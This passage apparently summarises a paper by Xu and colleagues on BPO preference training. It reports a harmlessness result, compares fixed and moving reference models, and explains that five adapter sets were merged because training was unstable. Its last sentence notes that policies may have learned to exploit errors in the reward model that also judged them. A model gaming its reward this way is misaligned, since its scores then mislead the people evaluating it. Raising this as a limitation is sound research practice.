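| Harmless answers | 96.9% ± 0.6 | 97.7% ± 1.4 |

A fixed reference gave worse results than a moving one even when the fixed reference was a fully trained BPO model, so the gain does not come simply from using a better model as the reference.

The moving reference made training unstable. With a single set of trainable adapter weights, performance deteriorated early, so Xu and colleagues trained five sets and then merged them. The same reward model labelled the comparisons and judged the final responses, so one cannot tell from the win rates whether the policies had learned to exploit its errors.
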